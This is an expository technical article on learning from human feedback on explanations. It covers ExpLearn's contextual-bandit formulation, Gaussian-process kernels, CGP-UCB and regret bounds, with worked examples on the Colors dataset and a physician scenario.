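# Learning from human feedback on explanations as well as predictions: bandit formulations and their guarantees

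## What is feedback on an explanation, and how are guarantees stated?

Learning from feedback on explanations is a branch of interactive machine learning in which a program offers a reason, called an explanation, with each prediction, and a person responds to both. The explanation can be a set of relevant features (such as pixels, words or symptoms), a ranking of those features, a path through a decision tree, a similar past example, or a chain of steps. The person's response is then used in training. Researchers study how to use these responses and how much they can prove about a program that learns from them.

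*Bandits for Learning to Explain from Explanations* (Behrens, Teso and Mottin, 2021) starts with a physician who uses a classifier to tell sick patients from healthy ones. Suppose the classifier correctly labels a lung ultrasound "sick", but its explanation highlights an image artefact, a streak left by the equipment. The physician can see that the streak has nothing to do with the lung. But if she can only enter a label, the correct label is the one the classifier already gave, and it doesn't distinguish a classifier that relies on the streak from one that relies on the lung.

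More labels do not always help a learner choose between rules. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built a toy dataset, now usually called Colors, in which every image is a grid of 5 × 5 coloured pixels. Images in one class satisfy two rules: the four corner pixels share a colour, and the three top-middle pixels all differ. Images in the other class satisfy neither, so even a million correct labels would give a learner no evidence for one rule over the other. Their network consistently picked the corner rule, whatever its random starting point. In a second dataset, Decoy MNIST, they added a grey patch to images of handwritten digits. The shade of the patch depended on the digit during training and was random in the test. The network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but 55% in the test. When it was trained on digits without patches, it reached 96% in the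 test. The training labels were all correct, but the network had no information that the patch was irrelevant.

### The loop

Teso and Kersting, in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, coined the term "explanatory interactive learning" for a loop that collects this missing information. In each round, the learner picks a case, predicts its label, computes an explanation, and shows all three to a person. The person corrects any errors in the prediction or the explanation, and the learner adds the response to its data and refits. The loop continues until the budget of questions runs out or the model is good enough.

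The feedback a person gives depends on what is wrong. If the prediction and explanation are both right, she does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, she supplies the right label and does not have to correct the explanation. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, she marks the parts that the explanation wrongly presents as relevant. The physician is in this last situation. In ordinary active learning, where the learner chooses which cases a person should label, she would have no way to report the error in the explanation.

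Seeing a learner's explanations changes what people believe about it. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students three training sessions with identical images, predictions and labels. After the session without explanations, 6 of the 17 believed that the system had learned the correct rule. The number was 11 when the session also showed highlighted pixels that settled on the right ones, and 2 when the highlighted pixels never did. The group was small and the students only watched, so the study provides little evidence about how well people correct explanations. Teso and Kersting (2018) warn in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, a longer version of the work, that the explanations of a barely trained model can be arbitrarily bad and may draw the person's attention to the wrong things. They suggest showing explanations only after some initial rounds.

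In their training experiments, a program replaced the person and always gave correct and complete corrections. Researchers still simulate feedback. For example, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, took the outlines of people that came with an existing image collection and treated everything outside them as if an annotator had marked it irrelevant. Real annotators will be slower and less consistent.

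### What a response tells the learner

The physician could respond to the streak in several ways, and they differ a good deal in how much they reveal. (The scan and the score in the table are made up for illustration.)

| Feedback | What the physician does | What the learner gets | What stays open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | Rates diagnosis and explanation together at 0.5 out of 1 | This pair is mediocre | Which half cost the points, and what would have scored higher |
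| Comparison | Prefers a version that highlights lung tissue | An order between two explanations | How far apart they are, and whether either is good |
| Correction | Crosses out the streak | A region to stop relying on | Where to look instead, unless she marks that too |
| Distinguishing feature | Names something this scan has and an earlier scan with another diagnosis lacks | A feature that separates the two cases | Whether it matters for other pairs |
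| Comment in words | Writes "sick, yes, but that streak comes from the probe" | Possibly all of the above | How to interpret the sentence |

Scoring requires the least vocabulary from the person, but Behrens and colleagues concede that it may not feel natural to users and mention rankings as an alternative.

*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) analyses a protocol in which the learner justifies each label by pointing to an earlier example. It might call an animal a zebra because an earlier animal was one. If the label is wrong, the teacher gives the right one and names a feature that tells the two animals apart, such as the absence of stripes. The teacher gives no feedback when the label is right, even if the reason is bad. Under this protocol, the physician would have to wait to correct the bad reason until the streak led to a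 wrong diagnosis, say on a healthy patient's scan.

Comments can carry the most information, but learning from them takes the most formal machinery. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) give the example of a reader who says a summary is mostly accurate but leaves out the main character's motivation. A score out of ten would not have identified that fault. To use the comment, however, the learner must be able to check which of its hypotheses the comment rules out, and Xu and colleagues have to assume that it can.

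Feedback on an explanation is sometimes a matter of opinion. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) distinguishes feedback that fixes an objective error from feedback that moves a model closer to the user's own view of the task. Relying on a streak from the probe is an objective error. But two competent physicians could disagree about whether fever should rank above cough in the explanation of a diagnosis, and their corrections would then pull the learner in opposite directions.

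All of this feedback is about the explanation, but its aim is to change how the classifier decides. It therefore matters whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what the prediction depended on. A faithful explanation can still show a bad reason for a prediction. Highlighting the streak is faithful if the classifier used it, and the physician can find the fault only if the explanation is faithful. An unfaithful explanation could highlight the lung when the prediction came from the streak, and she would give it full marks.

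Ross and colleagues found a case of this kind in a network trained on a dataset that joined measurements of flowers to measurements of tumours. The network averaged 92% accuracy on test cases, but accuracy fell to 81% when they removed the flower measurements, so it had been using them. LIME, a widely used tool that approximates a classifier around one case with a simple model, identified only one important feature, a tumour measurement. Someone correcting the network based on that explanation would have missed its use of the flower measurements. LIME explains a model after training, using only its inputs and outputs. Some newer methods build the explanation into the model, which Satriani and colleagues describe as making the explanation faithful by design.

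### Regret, and why a learner has to explore

Theorems about such learners bound regret, the number of mistakes, or the number of examples. Regret is used in bandit problems. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a case (the context), picks an option (the arm), and sees only that option's reward. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives the example of a doctor who observes how patients respond to the treatments she prescribes but never learns how they would have responded to the others. In Behrens and colleagues' formulation, used by their algorithm ExpLearn, the patient is the context, a diagnosis together with an explanation is the arm, and the physician's score is the reward.

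Regret is the reward lost by not picking the best arm each time. For a single recurring case, with T for the number of rounds, μ* for the average reward of the best arm and μ(a_t) for that of the arm picked in round t, *Tree Ensembles for Contextual Bandits* (2024) defines it as

R(T) = Σ_{t=1}^{T} (μ* − μ(a_t)).

With contexts, the best arm can change from patient to patient, and the comparison is with the best arm for each.

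Suppose a correct diagnosis has three possible explanations. Highlighting the streak scores 0.3 on average, highlighting the shadow of a rib 0.5, and highlighting lung tissue 0.8. The learner does not know these averages, and single scores scatter around them. It tries each explanation once and receives 0.35, 0.55 and 0.4. If it always picks the explanation with the best average so far, it now chooses the rib shadow. The average for the rib shadow settles around 0.5, still above the single 0.4 for lung tissue, so the learner never tries lung tissue again. Compared with always highlighting lung tissue, it loses 0.8 over the first three rounds and 0.3 in each of the next 97, or 29.9 in total. Picking at random for all 100 rounds would lose about 26.7. A learner that tries each explanation ten times and then stays with the best average loses 5 on the streak and 3 on the rib shadow, and nothing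 afterwards, provided that lung tissue has the best average by then.

This is the trade-off between exploitation and exploration. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes it as a balance between staying with the option that gave the highest rewards in the past and trying options that might give higher rewards in the future. Trying each arm ten times is a crude solution, because the wrong arm may still lead after thirty scores. Better algorithms keep returning to uncertain arms, but less and less often.

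A learner is no-regret if its average regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. For example, if total regret is √T, it is 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000, so the average falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The greedy learner stuck on the rib shadow keeps adding 0.3 to its regret every round, however long it runs.

Some bandit papers use "regret" differently. *Causal Contextual Bandits with Adaptive Context* (2024) measures simple regret, the gap in expected reward between the best arm and the one the learner recommends after an exploration period in which rewards don't count. In the example, the learner that tried everything ten times has a regret of 8 and a simple regret of zero.

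### Mistakes and samples

A mistake bound limits the total number of wrong predictions over any sequence of cases, whatever its length or order. Suppose patients count as ill when some blood value reaches a cut-off, and the cut-off is one of 1,024 candidate values. The learner keeps every candidate that fits the labels so far and predicts by majority vote. Whenever the prediction is wrong, at least half of the remaining candidates were wrong too, and the learner drops them. After ten mistakes only one candidate is left, so the learner never makes more than ten mistakes, however many patients it sees.

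The argument requires the setting to be realizable, meaning that some target in the learner's class fits all the feedback. Here the true cut-off must be among the 1,024, and every label must follow it. If a tired annotator mislabels one patient, the learner may discard the true cut-off, and the bound of ten no longer holds. Regret bounds usually tolerate noise in individual scores but require other assumptions. Behrens and colleagues assume that the physician's scores scatter around one fixed reward function, so their theorem does not cover a physician whose standards drift over the months.

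Sample complexity is the number of examples or interactions that suffices for a stated accuracy with a stated probability. Suppose patients now arrive at random from one population, and the learner uses the lowest blood value labelled ill as its cut-off. With 59 labelled patients, there is at least a 95% probability that the learner will misclassify at most 5% of future patients from the same population. It does worse only if none of the 59 patients has a value in a range that covers 5% of the population, and the probability of that is 0.95 to the power of 59, which is just under 0.05. This guarantee does not depend on the number of candidate cut-offs, which could be infinite.

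With infinitely many candidate cut-offs, though, there is no longer a bound on mistakes. Someone who chooses the patients can always present a value between the highest known healthy reading and the lowest known ill one. Whatever the learner predicts, the opposite label is still consistent with some cut-off, so the learner can be wrong in every round. Yet the same problem is easy to learn from random examples, so the theory measures difficulty separately in the two settings. As Bar Oz and colleagues recall, the VC dimension governs how many random examples a learner needs, and the Littlestone dimension governs how many mistakes it must make on the worst sequence.

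Regret cannot be converted into either of them. A classifier that gives 100 correct diagnoses, but whose explanations keep its score at 0.5 when 0.9 was attainable, has made no mistakes and has a regret of 40. Regret also depends on how good the available explanations are. If none would score above 0.4, a learner that earns 0.4 every time has no regret, even though the physician still has nothing she can use. None of these measures accounts for the person's effort, since a label, a score and a carefully worded comment each count as one response.

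### Where the idea came from

Explanations entered machine learning in the 1980s as logical proofs, which tied them to logic-based programs. Bar Oz and colleagues trace feature feedback to 1990, when Croft and Das used it in document retrieval. In the 2000s several groups let annotators mark relevant words or the passages that justified a label, and some found this as easy for people as labelling. In *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), Teso, Stammer and colleagues regard explanatory debugging as the first framework to build interactive learning explicitly around explanations. Its best-known prototype, EluciDebug (2015), sorted email, showed users which words had affected the sorting, and let them change the weights. In 2017 Ross and colleagues trained neural networks with a penalty for sensitivity to inputs that an annotator had marked irrelevant. Teso and Kersting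 (2019) then made such corrections part of an interactive learning loop. The evidence for these methods was experimental.

In 2018 Dasgupta and colleagues proved a mistake bound for the protocol with the zebra and the horse, in which the learner explains every prediction and the teacher answers with a feature. In 2021 Behrens and colleagues adopted the bandit formulation so that an existing regret bound would apply. They call ExpLearn the first algorithm with guarantees for learning from explanations, but it is the first only for learners that receive nothing except a score.

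## How does scoring predictions and explanations together become a bandit problem?

In the formulation of Behrens and colleagues, round t begins with an instance x_t, a list of numbers that describes one patient or one image. The learner answers with a label ŷ_t and an explanation ẑ_t. A person looks at all three and returns a single number,

f_t = f(x_t, ẑ_t, ŷ_t) + ε_t,

where f is her underlying standard and ε_t is the noise in how she applies it. In bandit terms, x_t is the context, the pair (ẑ_t, ŷ_t) is the arm and f_t is the reward. The learner does not know f and has to estimate it well enough to find the pairs that score highly.

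The regret of round t is

r_t = sup_{z,y} f(x_t, z, y) − f(x_t, ẑ_t, ŷ_t),

where "sup" stands for the highest value that any explanation and label could reach on this instance. Cumulative regret, R_T, is the sum of r_t over T rounds. ExpLearn takes its algorithm from Krause and Ong (2011), in *Contextual Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, who point out that the best action for each context is a harder benchmark than one best action overall, because the learner has to learn the whole mapping from contexts to best actions.

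Behrens and colleagues treat the label and the explanation as one arm because each constrains the other. Fever and a dry cough support "pneumonia" but not "healthy", so choosing the two separately could easily produce a mismatch. ExpLearn therefore searches over pairs and shows the pair it rates best, instead of having a second program explain a classifier's output. It also takes cases in the order they arrive, whereas the learner in Teso and Kersting's loop picks which case to ask about.

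### One round on the Colors images

Behrens and colleagues tried this on Colors, a dataset of toy 5 × 5 pixel images on which a corner rule and a top-middle rule always agree. They chose one rule as the true one and derived the correct explanation from it. In the simplest version, an explanation is a mask, a list of 25 zeros and ones that marks each pixel as irrelevant or relevant. The correct mask has ones at the four corners if the corner rule is true, and at the three top-middle pixels if the top-middle rule is true. Scores can distinguish the two rules because they depend on the mask.

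A program simulates the person's feedback. It computes the cosine similarity between the learner's mask and the correct one, then negates it if the label is wrong. For masks, cosine similarity is the number of pixels the two masks share, divided by the square root of the product of their sizes.

Suppose the corner rule is true and a positive image arrives. The learner outputs "positive" and highlights the two upper corners and two pixels near the centre. This mask and the correct one each have four pixels and share two, so the similarity is 2/√(4 × 4) = 0.5 and the score is +0.5. Had the learner output "negative" with the same mask, the score would have been −0.5. The best label and mask together score +1, so the regret is 0.5 in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

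Other masks give the following scores on the same image.

| Highlighted pixels | Score with the right label | Score with the wrong label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The four corners | +1 | −1 |
| Two corners and two other pixels | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| One corner and nothing else | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| The four corners and twelve other pixels | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| All 25 pixels | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| The three top-middle pixels | 0 | 0 |

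Three different masks score 0.5. One is half wrong, one is incomplete, and one includes the right pixels among many irrelevant ones. Written corrections would differ for each mask, but the learner receives the same score for all three.

The bottom row is more troubling. A learner that follows the top-middle rule, highlights the top-middle pixels and labels every image correctly earns 0 in every round, and so does one that highlights the same pixels and gets every label wrong. About one mask in sixteen misses all four corners, and for those masks the score doesn't depend on whether the label is right. The right-hand column is also odd because, once the label is wrong, a better mask lowers the score. It makes some sense to penalize good evidence attached to a bad conclusion, but a learner stuck on the wrong label could raise its score by highlighting worse pixels.

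A different scale would partly fix this problem. If right labels scored between 0.6 and 1 and wrong ones between 0 and 0.4, depending on the mask, the learner could tell from any score whether the label was right, as long as the noise stayed small. The person could also score the label and the explanation separately, and the program could combine the two numbers into a reward. Someone would still have to decide how much a correct diagnosis should count relative to a good explanation. In the Colors experiments, the multiplication sets this weighting, while a physician who gives a single score sets it herself, probably without noticing.

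There are 2²⁵ possible masks and two labels, which makes 67,108,864 arms. At ten seconds per score, a person would need about 21 years of nonstop work to score every arm once for a single image. Each additional feature doubles the number of arms. Bandit researchers call this kind of problem combinatorial. *Bayesian Analysis of Combinatorial Gaussian Process Bandits* (2023) notes that having so many options makes it difficult to explore efficiently, and that even finding the option that currently looks best can be a hard optimisation problem.

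The learner cannot try every explanation ten times here, as it did with the three explanations of the lung scan, so it has to assume that similar pairs get similar scores. Krause and Ong note that without such an assumption, one action could have a reward of 1 and all the others 0, and with infinitely many actions no algorithm would find the good one in finite time.

### Spreading a score to similar pairs

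ExpLearn makes this assumption with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that uses a few measurements to estimate unmeasured cases, with an error bar on each estimate.

A Gaussian process builds on the normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean (the best estimate) and a standard deviation (the typical size of the error). If two unknown quantities are jointly normal and correlated, measuring one shifts the estimate of the other and reduces its standard deviation. A Gaussian process extends this to every possible input by treating the unknown scores f(ξ) of all triples ξ = (x, z, y) as jointly normal. The kernel k(ξ, ξ′) gives the covariance between the scores of two triples. *A Visual Exploration of Gaussian Processes* (2019) explains that the choice of kernel determines which functions are probable before any data arrive. Usually every triple starts with a mean of 0. If k(ξ, ξ) =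 1, every triple also starts with a standard deviation of 1.

After T scores, the updated mean and variance for any triple ξ are

μ_T(ξ) = k_T(ξ)ᵀ (K_T + vI)⁻¹ f_T

σ_T²(ξ) = k(ξ, ξ) − k_T(ξ)ᵀ (K_T + vI)⁻¹ k_T(ξ).

Here f_T is the list of scores so far, k_T(ξ) lists the similarity of ξ to each scored triple, K_T is the table of similarities among the scored triples, v is the variance of the noise in a score, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of past scores, and triples similar to ξ generally get more weight. The inverted matrix accounts for noise and overlap, so ten scores for nearly identical triples do not count as ten independent pieces of evidence.

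With a single score f₁, the formulas shrink to something a reader can check by hand:

μ(ξ) = k·f₁/(1 + v) and σ²(ξ) = 1 − k²/(1 + v),

where k is the similarity between ξ and the scored triple. Take the +0.5 from the round above, set v to 0.25, and stay with the same image and the same label. For the similarity between explanations, use the cosine similarity between masks, which is a valid kernel. The mask that the learner has just shown has k = 1, so its estimate is 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.45. The estimate is below the score of 0.5 because the score is noisy and the model started from 0. A mask that shares three of its four pixels with the first has k = 0.75, and its estimate is 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.74. A four-pixel mask with no pixel in common has k = 0 and keeps its starting values of 0 and 1.

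Many masks share three pixels with the first one. Replacing a central pixel with the bottom-left corner raises the true score to 0.75, while replacing a corner with another central pixel lowers it to 0.25. The model estimates 0.3 for both masks because a score for a whole mask does not show which pixels contributed to it. The learner needs more scores, for masks that overlap in different ways, to tell the good pixels from the bad ones.

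The variance formula doesn't include the scores, so the error bars depend on which pairs the person has scored and how similar the new pair is to them. They shrink just as fast when the scores contradict one another. If a physician rates the same explanation 0.9 on Monday and 0.1 on Friday, the error bars are the same as if she had rated it 0.5 both times.

### Choosing what to show next

ExpLearn uses these estimates in a rule called CGP-UCB, for contextual Gaussian process upper confidence bound. In round t it shows the pair

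(ẑ_t, ŷ_t) = argmax_{z,y} [ μ_{t−1}(x_t, z, y) + √β_t · σ_{t−1}(x_t, z, y) ],

that is, the pair with the largest sum of estimated score and weighted uncertainty, based on all earlier rounds. The number β_t sets how much uncertainty counts. The table shows what the rule would do next on the same image if it had to choose among the three masks, still with the right label.

| Mask | Mean | Standard deviation | Sum at √β = 0.2 | Sum at √β = 1 | Sum at √β = 2 |
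| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The mask already scored | 0.40 | 0.45 | **0.49** | 0.85 | 1.29 |
| Three pixels in common | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.45 | **1.04** | 1.78 |
| No pixel in common | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | **2.00** |

The learner repeats what worked when β is low, tries a variation on it when β is moderate, and tries something entirely different when β is high.

The rule can choose a pair because its estimate is high or because its estimate is uncertain. If a pair chosen for its uncertainty scores badly, both its estimate and its uncertainty fall, and other pairs rank above it. The greedy learner settled on the rib shadow after one unlucky score for lung tissue. This rule avoids that mistake because each further score for the rib shadow narrows its error bar, while lung tissue, with only one score, keeps a wide one and is eventually chosen again. Behrens and colleagues let β_t grow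 slowly so that the learner keeps returning to neglected pairs. Krause and Ong proved that with a suitable β_t the rule is no-regret, provided that f fits the kernel.

Computing the argmax can be difficult. For a Colors image, a computer could in principle evaluate all 67 million pairs, but it would have to repeat this for every new image. With a hundred features, evaluating every pair would be infeasible. Behrens and colleagues acknowledge that the maximisation is NP-hard for some explanations and kernels, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time. They suggest using an approximate maximum except in special cases, such as linear kernels, that have efficient solvers.

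### Four kinds of explanation

The model works with any type of explanation, not just masks, as long as there is a kernel that measures how similar two explanations are. Behrens and colleagues count this as a main advantage over earlier methods, each of which handled one type of explanation. They go through four types, and for each the designer needs an idea of how people will score explanations (the reward) and a way to generalise from those scores (the kernel). The reward and the kernel need not use the same formula. But if the kernel treats two explanations as similar when the person sees them as very different, the learner will generalise scores to explanations where they don't apply.

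**Feature relevance** is the type of explanation in the worked round: each feature is relevant or it isn't. An explanation of a pneumonia diagnosis might mark fever and dry cough and leave out skin rash. Behrens and colleagues propose kernels on sets, and rewards based on the Hamming or the Jaccard distance between the learner's set and the correct one. Hamming distance counts the features on which two sets disagree. Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared features by the number in either set. The choice matters when few features are relevant, because a person who scores by agreement then gives high marks to an empty explanation. The mask with two corners and two central pixels has a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the correct mask and a Jaccard similarity of 0.33, but it agrees with the correct mask on 21 of 25 pixels (0.84). A mask that highlights nothing also agrees on 21 of 25.

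**Feature importance** gives each feature a number, positive if the feature supports the label and negative if it counts against it. The reward is the cosine similarity between two lists of these numbers. The standard linear, polynomial and radial basis function (RBF) kernels all work on such lists. The RBF kernel is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If each of 25 pixels can be scored −1, 0 or +1, each label has about 847 billion possible explanations.

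With signed explanations, the Colors reward can give a wrong answer the maximum score. Suppose the learner reverses every sign in the correct explanation and also gives the wrong label. The cosine similarity is −1, and the wrong label multiplies it by −1, so the score is +1, the same as for a perfect answer. If the program computes the reward exactly as Behrens and colleagues define it, a learner could mislabel every image and have no regret. Rescaling the similarity to run from 0 to 1 before applying the sign for the label would fix this, because the reversed explanation would then score 0.

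**Feature ranking** keeps only the order of importance. The reward grows with the number of pairs of features that two rankings put in the same order. Jiao and Vert (2018), in *The Kendall and Mallows Kernels for Permutations*, define the matching kernel as

(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

If the physician ranks fever over cough over breathlessness and the learner ranks fever over breathlessness over cough, they agree on the order of two pairs of symptoms and disagree on one, so the similarity is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. The similarity ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

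A similarity measure is a valid kernel only if it is positive definite. Otherwise it could produce negative variances in the formulas above, for example by making A perfectly correlated with B, and B with C, but A uncorrelated with C. Jiao and Vert prove that their measure is positive definite by turning each ranking into a list with one entry per pair of features, positive or negative according to their order, and showing that the similarity of two rankings is the inner product of their lists. They also extend the kernel to partial rankings, which is useful for explanations because a physician may have firm views on the top three symptoms and none on the order of the other twenty.

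**Feature traces** are sequences of steps, such as a case's path through a decision tree: the temperature is not below 37, it is above 39, therefore high-risk pneumonia. The person starts at the root and checks each step, and the reward is proportional to the longest stretch that matches the correct sequence. Two traces can contain the same conditions in a different order, which a kernel on sets would ignore. Behrens and colleagues suggest the kernels from *Kernels on Prolog Proof Trees* (Passerini, Frasconi and De Raedt, 2006), which measure the similarity of two proofs written in the logic programming language Prolog.

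### Adding kernels or multiplying them

The model needs a kernel on whole triples, but the designer usually has three separate kernels: k_X for instances, k_Z for explanations and k_Y for labels. The two standard ways to combine them are to add the three similarities (written ⊕) or multiply them (written ⊗). This choice determines whether the learner can offer different patients different explanations.

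Start with the sum. The estimated score of a triple is always a weighted sum of its similarities to the scored triples, with some weights α_i that depend on the scores. Under a sum kernel it splits into three parts:

μ(x, z, y) = Σ_i α_i [k_X(x, x_i) + k_Z(z, z_i) + k_Y(y, y_i)]
= Σ_i α_i k_X(x, x_i) + Σ_i α_i k_Z(z, z_i) + Σ_i α_i k_Y(y, y_i)
= f_X(x) + f_Z(z) + f_Y(y).

Now compare two explanations z and z′ for the same patient and the same label. The terms for the patient and the label cancel:

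μ(x, z, y) − μ(x, z′, y) = f_Z(z) − f_Z(z′).

The difference between two explanations' scores contains neither x nor y, so a model that scores "fever" above "rash" as an explanation for one patient does so for every patient, whatever the diagnosis. Behrens and colleagues draw this conclusion about explanations, but the same cancellation applies to labels. The difference between "sick" and "healthy" is f_Y(sick) − f_Y(healthy), which doesn't depend on the patient. A learner with a pure sum kernel would therefore give every patient the same diagnosis, apart from variations due to exploration.

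With a product kernel, the estimate is

μ(x, z, y) = Σ_i α_i k_X(x, x_i) k_Z(z, z_i) k_Y(y, y_i),

and nothing cancels. How much a past score counts for z now depends on how similar the earlier patient was to this one. Krause and Ong describe the product as a conjunction: two context-action pairs are similar if the contexts are similar and the actions are similar.

A small example shows how product and sum kernels differ. One patient has pneumonia and another has measles, and both are correctly labelled "sick". The physician scores "cough" 0.9 as the explanation for the pneumonia patient and "rash" 0.9 for the measles patient. Suppose the two patients have a similarity of 0, as do the two explanations, and the noise variance is again 0.25. With a product kernel, the model estimates 0.72 for each pair she scored and 0 for the swapped pairs, cough for measles and rash for pneumonia. With a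 sum kernel (half the patient similarity plus half the explanation similarity, leaving out the label because it is the same throughout), it estimates 0.72 for all four pairs. Its estimate for rash with pneumonia, for example, adds a contribution from the score for rash with measles, which shares the explanation, to one from the score for cough with pneumonia, which shares the patient.

More scores would not make the additive form fit. Suppose the physician also rates both swapped pairs at 0.1. Any function of the form f_X(x) + f_Z(z) gives the two correct pairs the same total as the two swapped pairs, but the physician's totals are 1.8 and 0.2. The closest fit is 0.5 for every pair, which leaves the learner with no preference.

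The general property behind this is universality. A universal kernel, such as the RBF kernel, can approximate any continuous function on its domain as closely as desired. The sum of universal kernels is not universal, as the two patients show, but the product is. Behrens and colleagues cite several proofs of the product result, including one in *Characteristic and Universal Tensor Product Kernels* (Szabó and Sriperumbudur, 2017). Behrens and colleagues therefore recommend k_X ⊗ k_Z ⊗ k_Y as the safe choice.

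The product is safer than the sum but needs more scores. Suppose two images have a similarity of 0.2 and the learner has just received a score for the corner mask on one of them. Under the product, only a fifth of the resulting change in its estimate carries over to the same mask and label on the other image. Under a sum, most of it would. When the same explanation is right for every case, the sum learns faster, and Behrens and colleagues note that simpler, non-universal kernels may need fewer examples in practice. The number of scores needed also grows with the number of features that matter. In the simulations of *High-dimensional Nonparametric Contextual Bandit Problem* (2025), CGP-UCB did well when one input dimension affected the reward, but with ten or more its regret grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds, so it was hardly learning. For comparison, a Colors mask alone has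 25 dimensions.

In their experiments, Behrens and colleagues compared the full product with a compromise, (k_X ⊕ k_Z) ⊗ k_Y, which adds the similarities of instances and explanations and multiplies the sum by the similarity of labels. The estimate has the form g_y(x) + h_y(z), with separate functions g and h for each label. This form lets the diagnosis vary with the patient and the ranking of explanations vary with the diagnosis, but two patients with the same diagnosis still get the same ranking.

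Even on Colors with relevance masks, where the four corners are the right explanation for every image, the compromise cannot reproduce the reward exactly. With the label "positive", the corner mask is the best choice on a positive image and the worst on a negative one, where the label is wrong, so its rank depends on the image, which this restriction does not allow. The misfit does little harm because it concerns wrongly labelled pairs, which the learner should avoid anyway and can rule out with a low g_y(x). In the experiments, the compromise generally did better on Colors than the full product.

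Every base kernel in those experiments, including the one for labels, was an RBF kernel, which is never negative. With labels 0 and 1 and a length scale of 1, the similarity between the two labels is 0.61. After the score of +0.5 in the worked round, a product kernel would raise the estimate for the same mask with the opposite label to 0.24, when the true score is −0.5. The learner has to try wrong labels to correct this estimate. A label kernel that is +1 for equal labels and −1 for different ones would put the estimate at −0.4 immediately. That kernel is not universal, and it works only because the designer already knows that the score changes sign with the label, a rule that a physician's scores may not follow.

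## What does the regret bound promise, and after how many scored answers?

ExpLearn's guarantee is a theorem by Krause and Ong, which Behrens and colleagues apply to triples of instance, explanation and label. It has two main conditions. The reward function f must have a norm of at most B, where the norm measures how complicated f is under the chosen kernel. The noise in each score must never exceed σ, and it must average zero whatever happened in earlier rounds. Choose a failure probability δ and run CGP-UCB with

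β_t = 2B² + 300 γ_t ln³(t/δ).

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total regret after any number of rounds T satisfies

R_T ≤ √(C₁ T β_T γ_T) + 2, where C₁ = 8/ln(1 + σ⁻²).

Behrens and colleagues write ω for B and state only the order of the bound, √(T γ_T β_T), with C₁ left out.

The quantity γ_T is the information gain, the most that T scores can reveal about f:

γ_T = max ½ ln det(I + σ⁻² K_A),

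where A ranges over all choices of T triples and K_A is the table of their similarities. Take σ² = 0.25, the noise variance from the worked round on Colors. The first score yields ½ ln 5 = 0.80. A second score for the same triple adds only 0.29, while a score for an unrelated triple adds another 0.80. If no two triples were similar, γ_T would be 0.80T and the bound would stay above T forever. The theorem is useful only when similarity makes later scores partly redundant.

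### Why the bound holds

The argument comes from Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, who proved it for bandits without contexts. It begins with the error bars. Apart from a failure probability of δ, they must contain the true reward of every triple in every round:

|f(ξ) − μ_{t−1}(ξ)| ≤ √β_t σ_{t−1}(ξ).

Let ξ* be the best pair for the current patient and ξ_t the pair the learner shows. The learner shows the pair whose error bar reaches highest, so f(ξ*) cannot lie above the top of the bar for ξ_t. And f(ξ_t) cannot lie below the bottom of the same bar. The regret is therefore at most the length of that bar:

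r_t ≤ 2√β_t σ_{t−1}(ξ_t).

In the worked round, with √β = 1, the learner chose a mask with an estimate of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.74. If the error bars are valid, no mask scores above 1.04 and the chosen mask scores at least −0.44, so the regret is at most 1.48.

A round can only be costly, then, if the learner shows a pair it is unsure about, and scoring that pair makes it less unsure. The information gain limits how often this can happen. The scores that the learner actually collects carry the information ½ Σ ln(1 + σ⁻² σ²_{t−1}(ξ_t)), which is at most γ_T. Since no variance exceeds 1, it follows that

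Σ σ²_{t−1}(ξ_t) ≤ 2γ_T / ln(1 + σ⁻²).

Squaring the bound on r_t and summing over rounds gives Σ r_t² ≤ C₁ β_T γ_T. The theorem then follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, R_T² ≤ T Σ r_t². The extra 2 covers the case where the learner chooses from a continuous range of options, which the proof has to approximate with a grid.

The patients can arrive in any order, because ξ* and ξ_t always concern the same patient. But the bound limits only the total regret over the patients who came. An average regret of 0.1 could mean that nine patients got perfect answers and a tenth got a worthless one.

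### How many scores it takes

Dividing the bound by T and ignoring the 2 gives the number of scores that suffices for an average regret of ε:

T ≥ C₁ β_T γ_T / ε².

Both β_T and γ_T grow with T, so halving ε takes somewhat more than four times as many scores.

If scores run from 0 to 1, no learner can lose more than T over T rounds, so a bound above T is uninformative. With C₁ = 1, γ_T = 1, B = 0 and δ = 0.05, the bound drops below T after about 1.5 million scores. These values are too optimistic. A norm of 0 would mean that every pair scores 0. If σ² = 0.25 and the kernel gives every triple a variance of 1, the information gain γ_T is at least ½ ln(1 + 4T), which exceeds 1 from the second score on. With that minimum, the true C₁ of 4.97 and B = 1, the bound drops below T only after 3.1 billion scores.

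We can see how a real kernel changes these numbers in a case that fits the theorem exactly. The same positive Colors image comes back in every round, and the correct mask is the four corners. The kernel is the cosine similarity between masks, multiplied by −1 when the labels differ. The reward of any pair is then its similarity to the ideal pair, so the norm is exactly 1. The most informative plan scores each of the 25 single-pixel masks equally often, which gives γ_T = 12.5 ln(1 + 0.16T).

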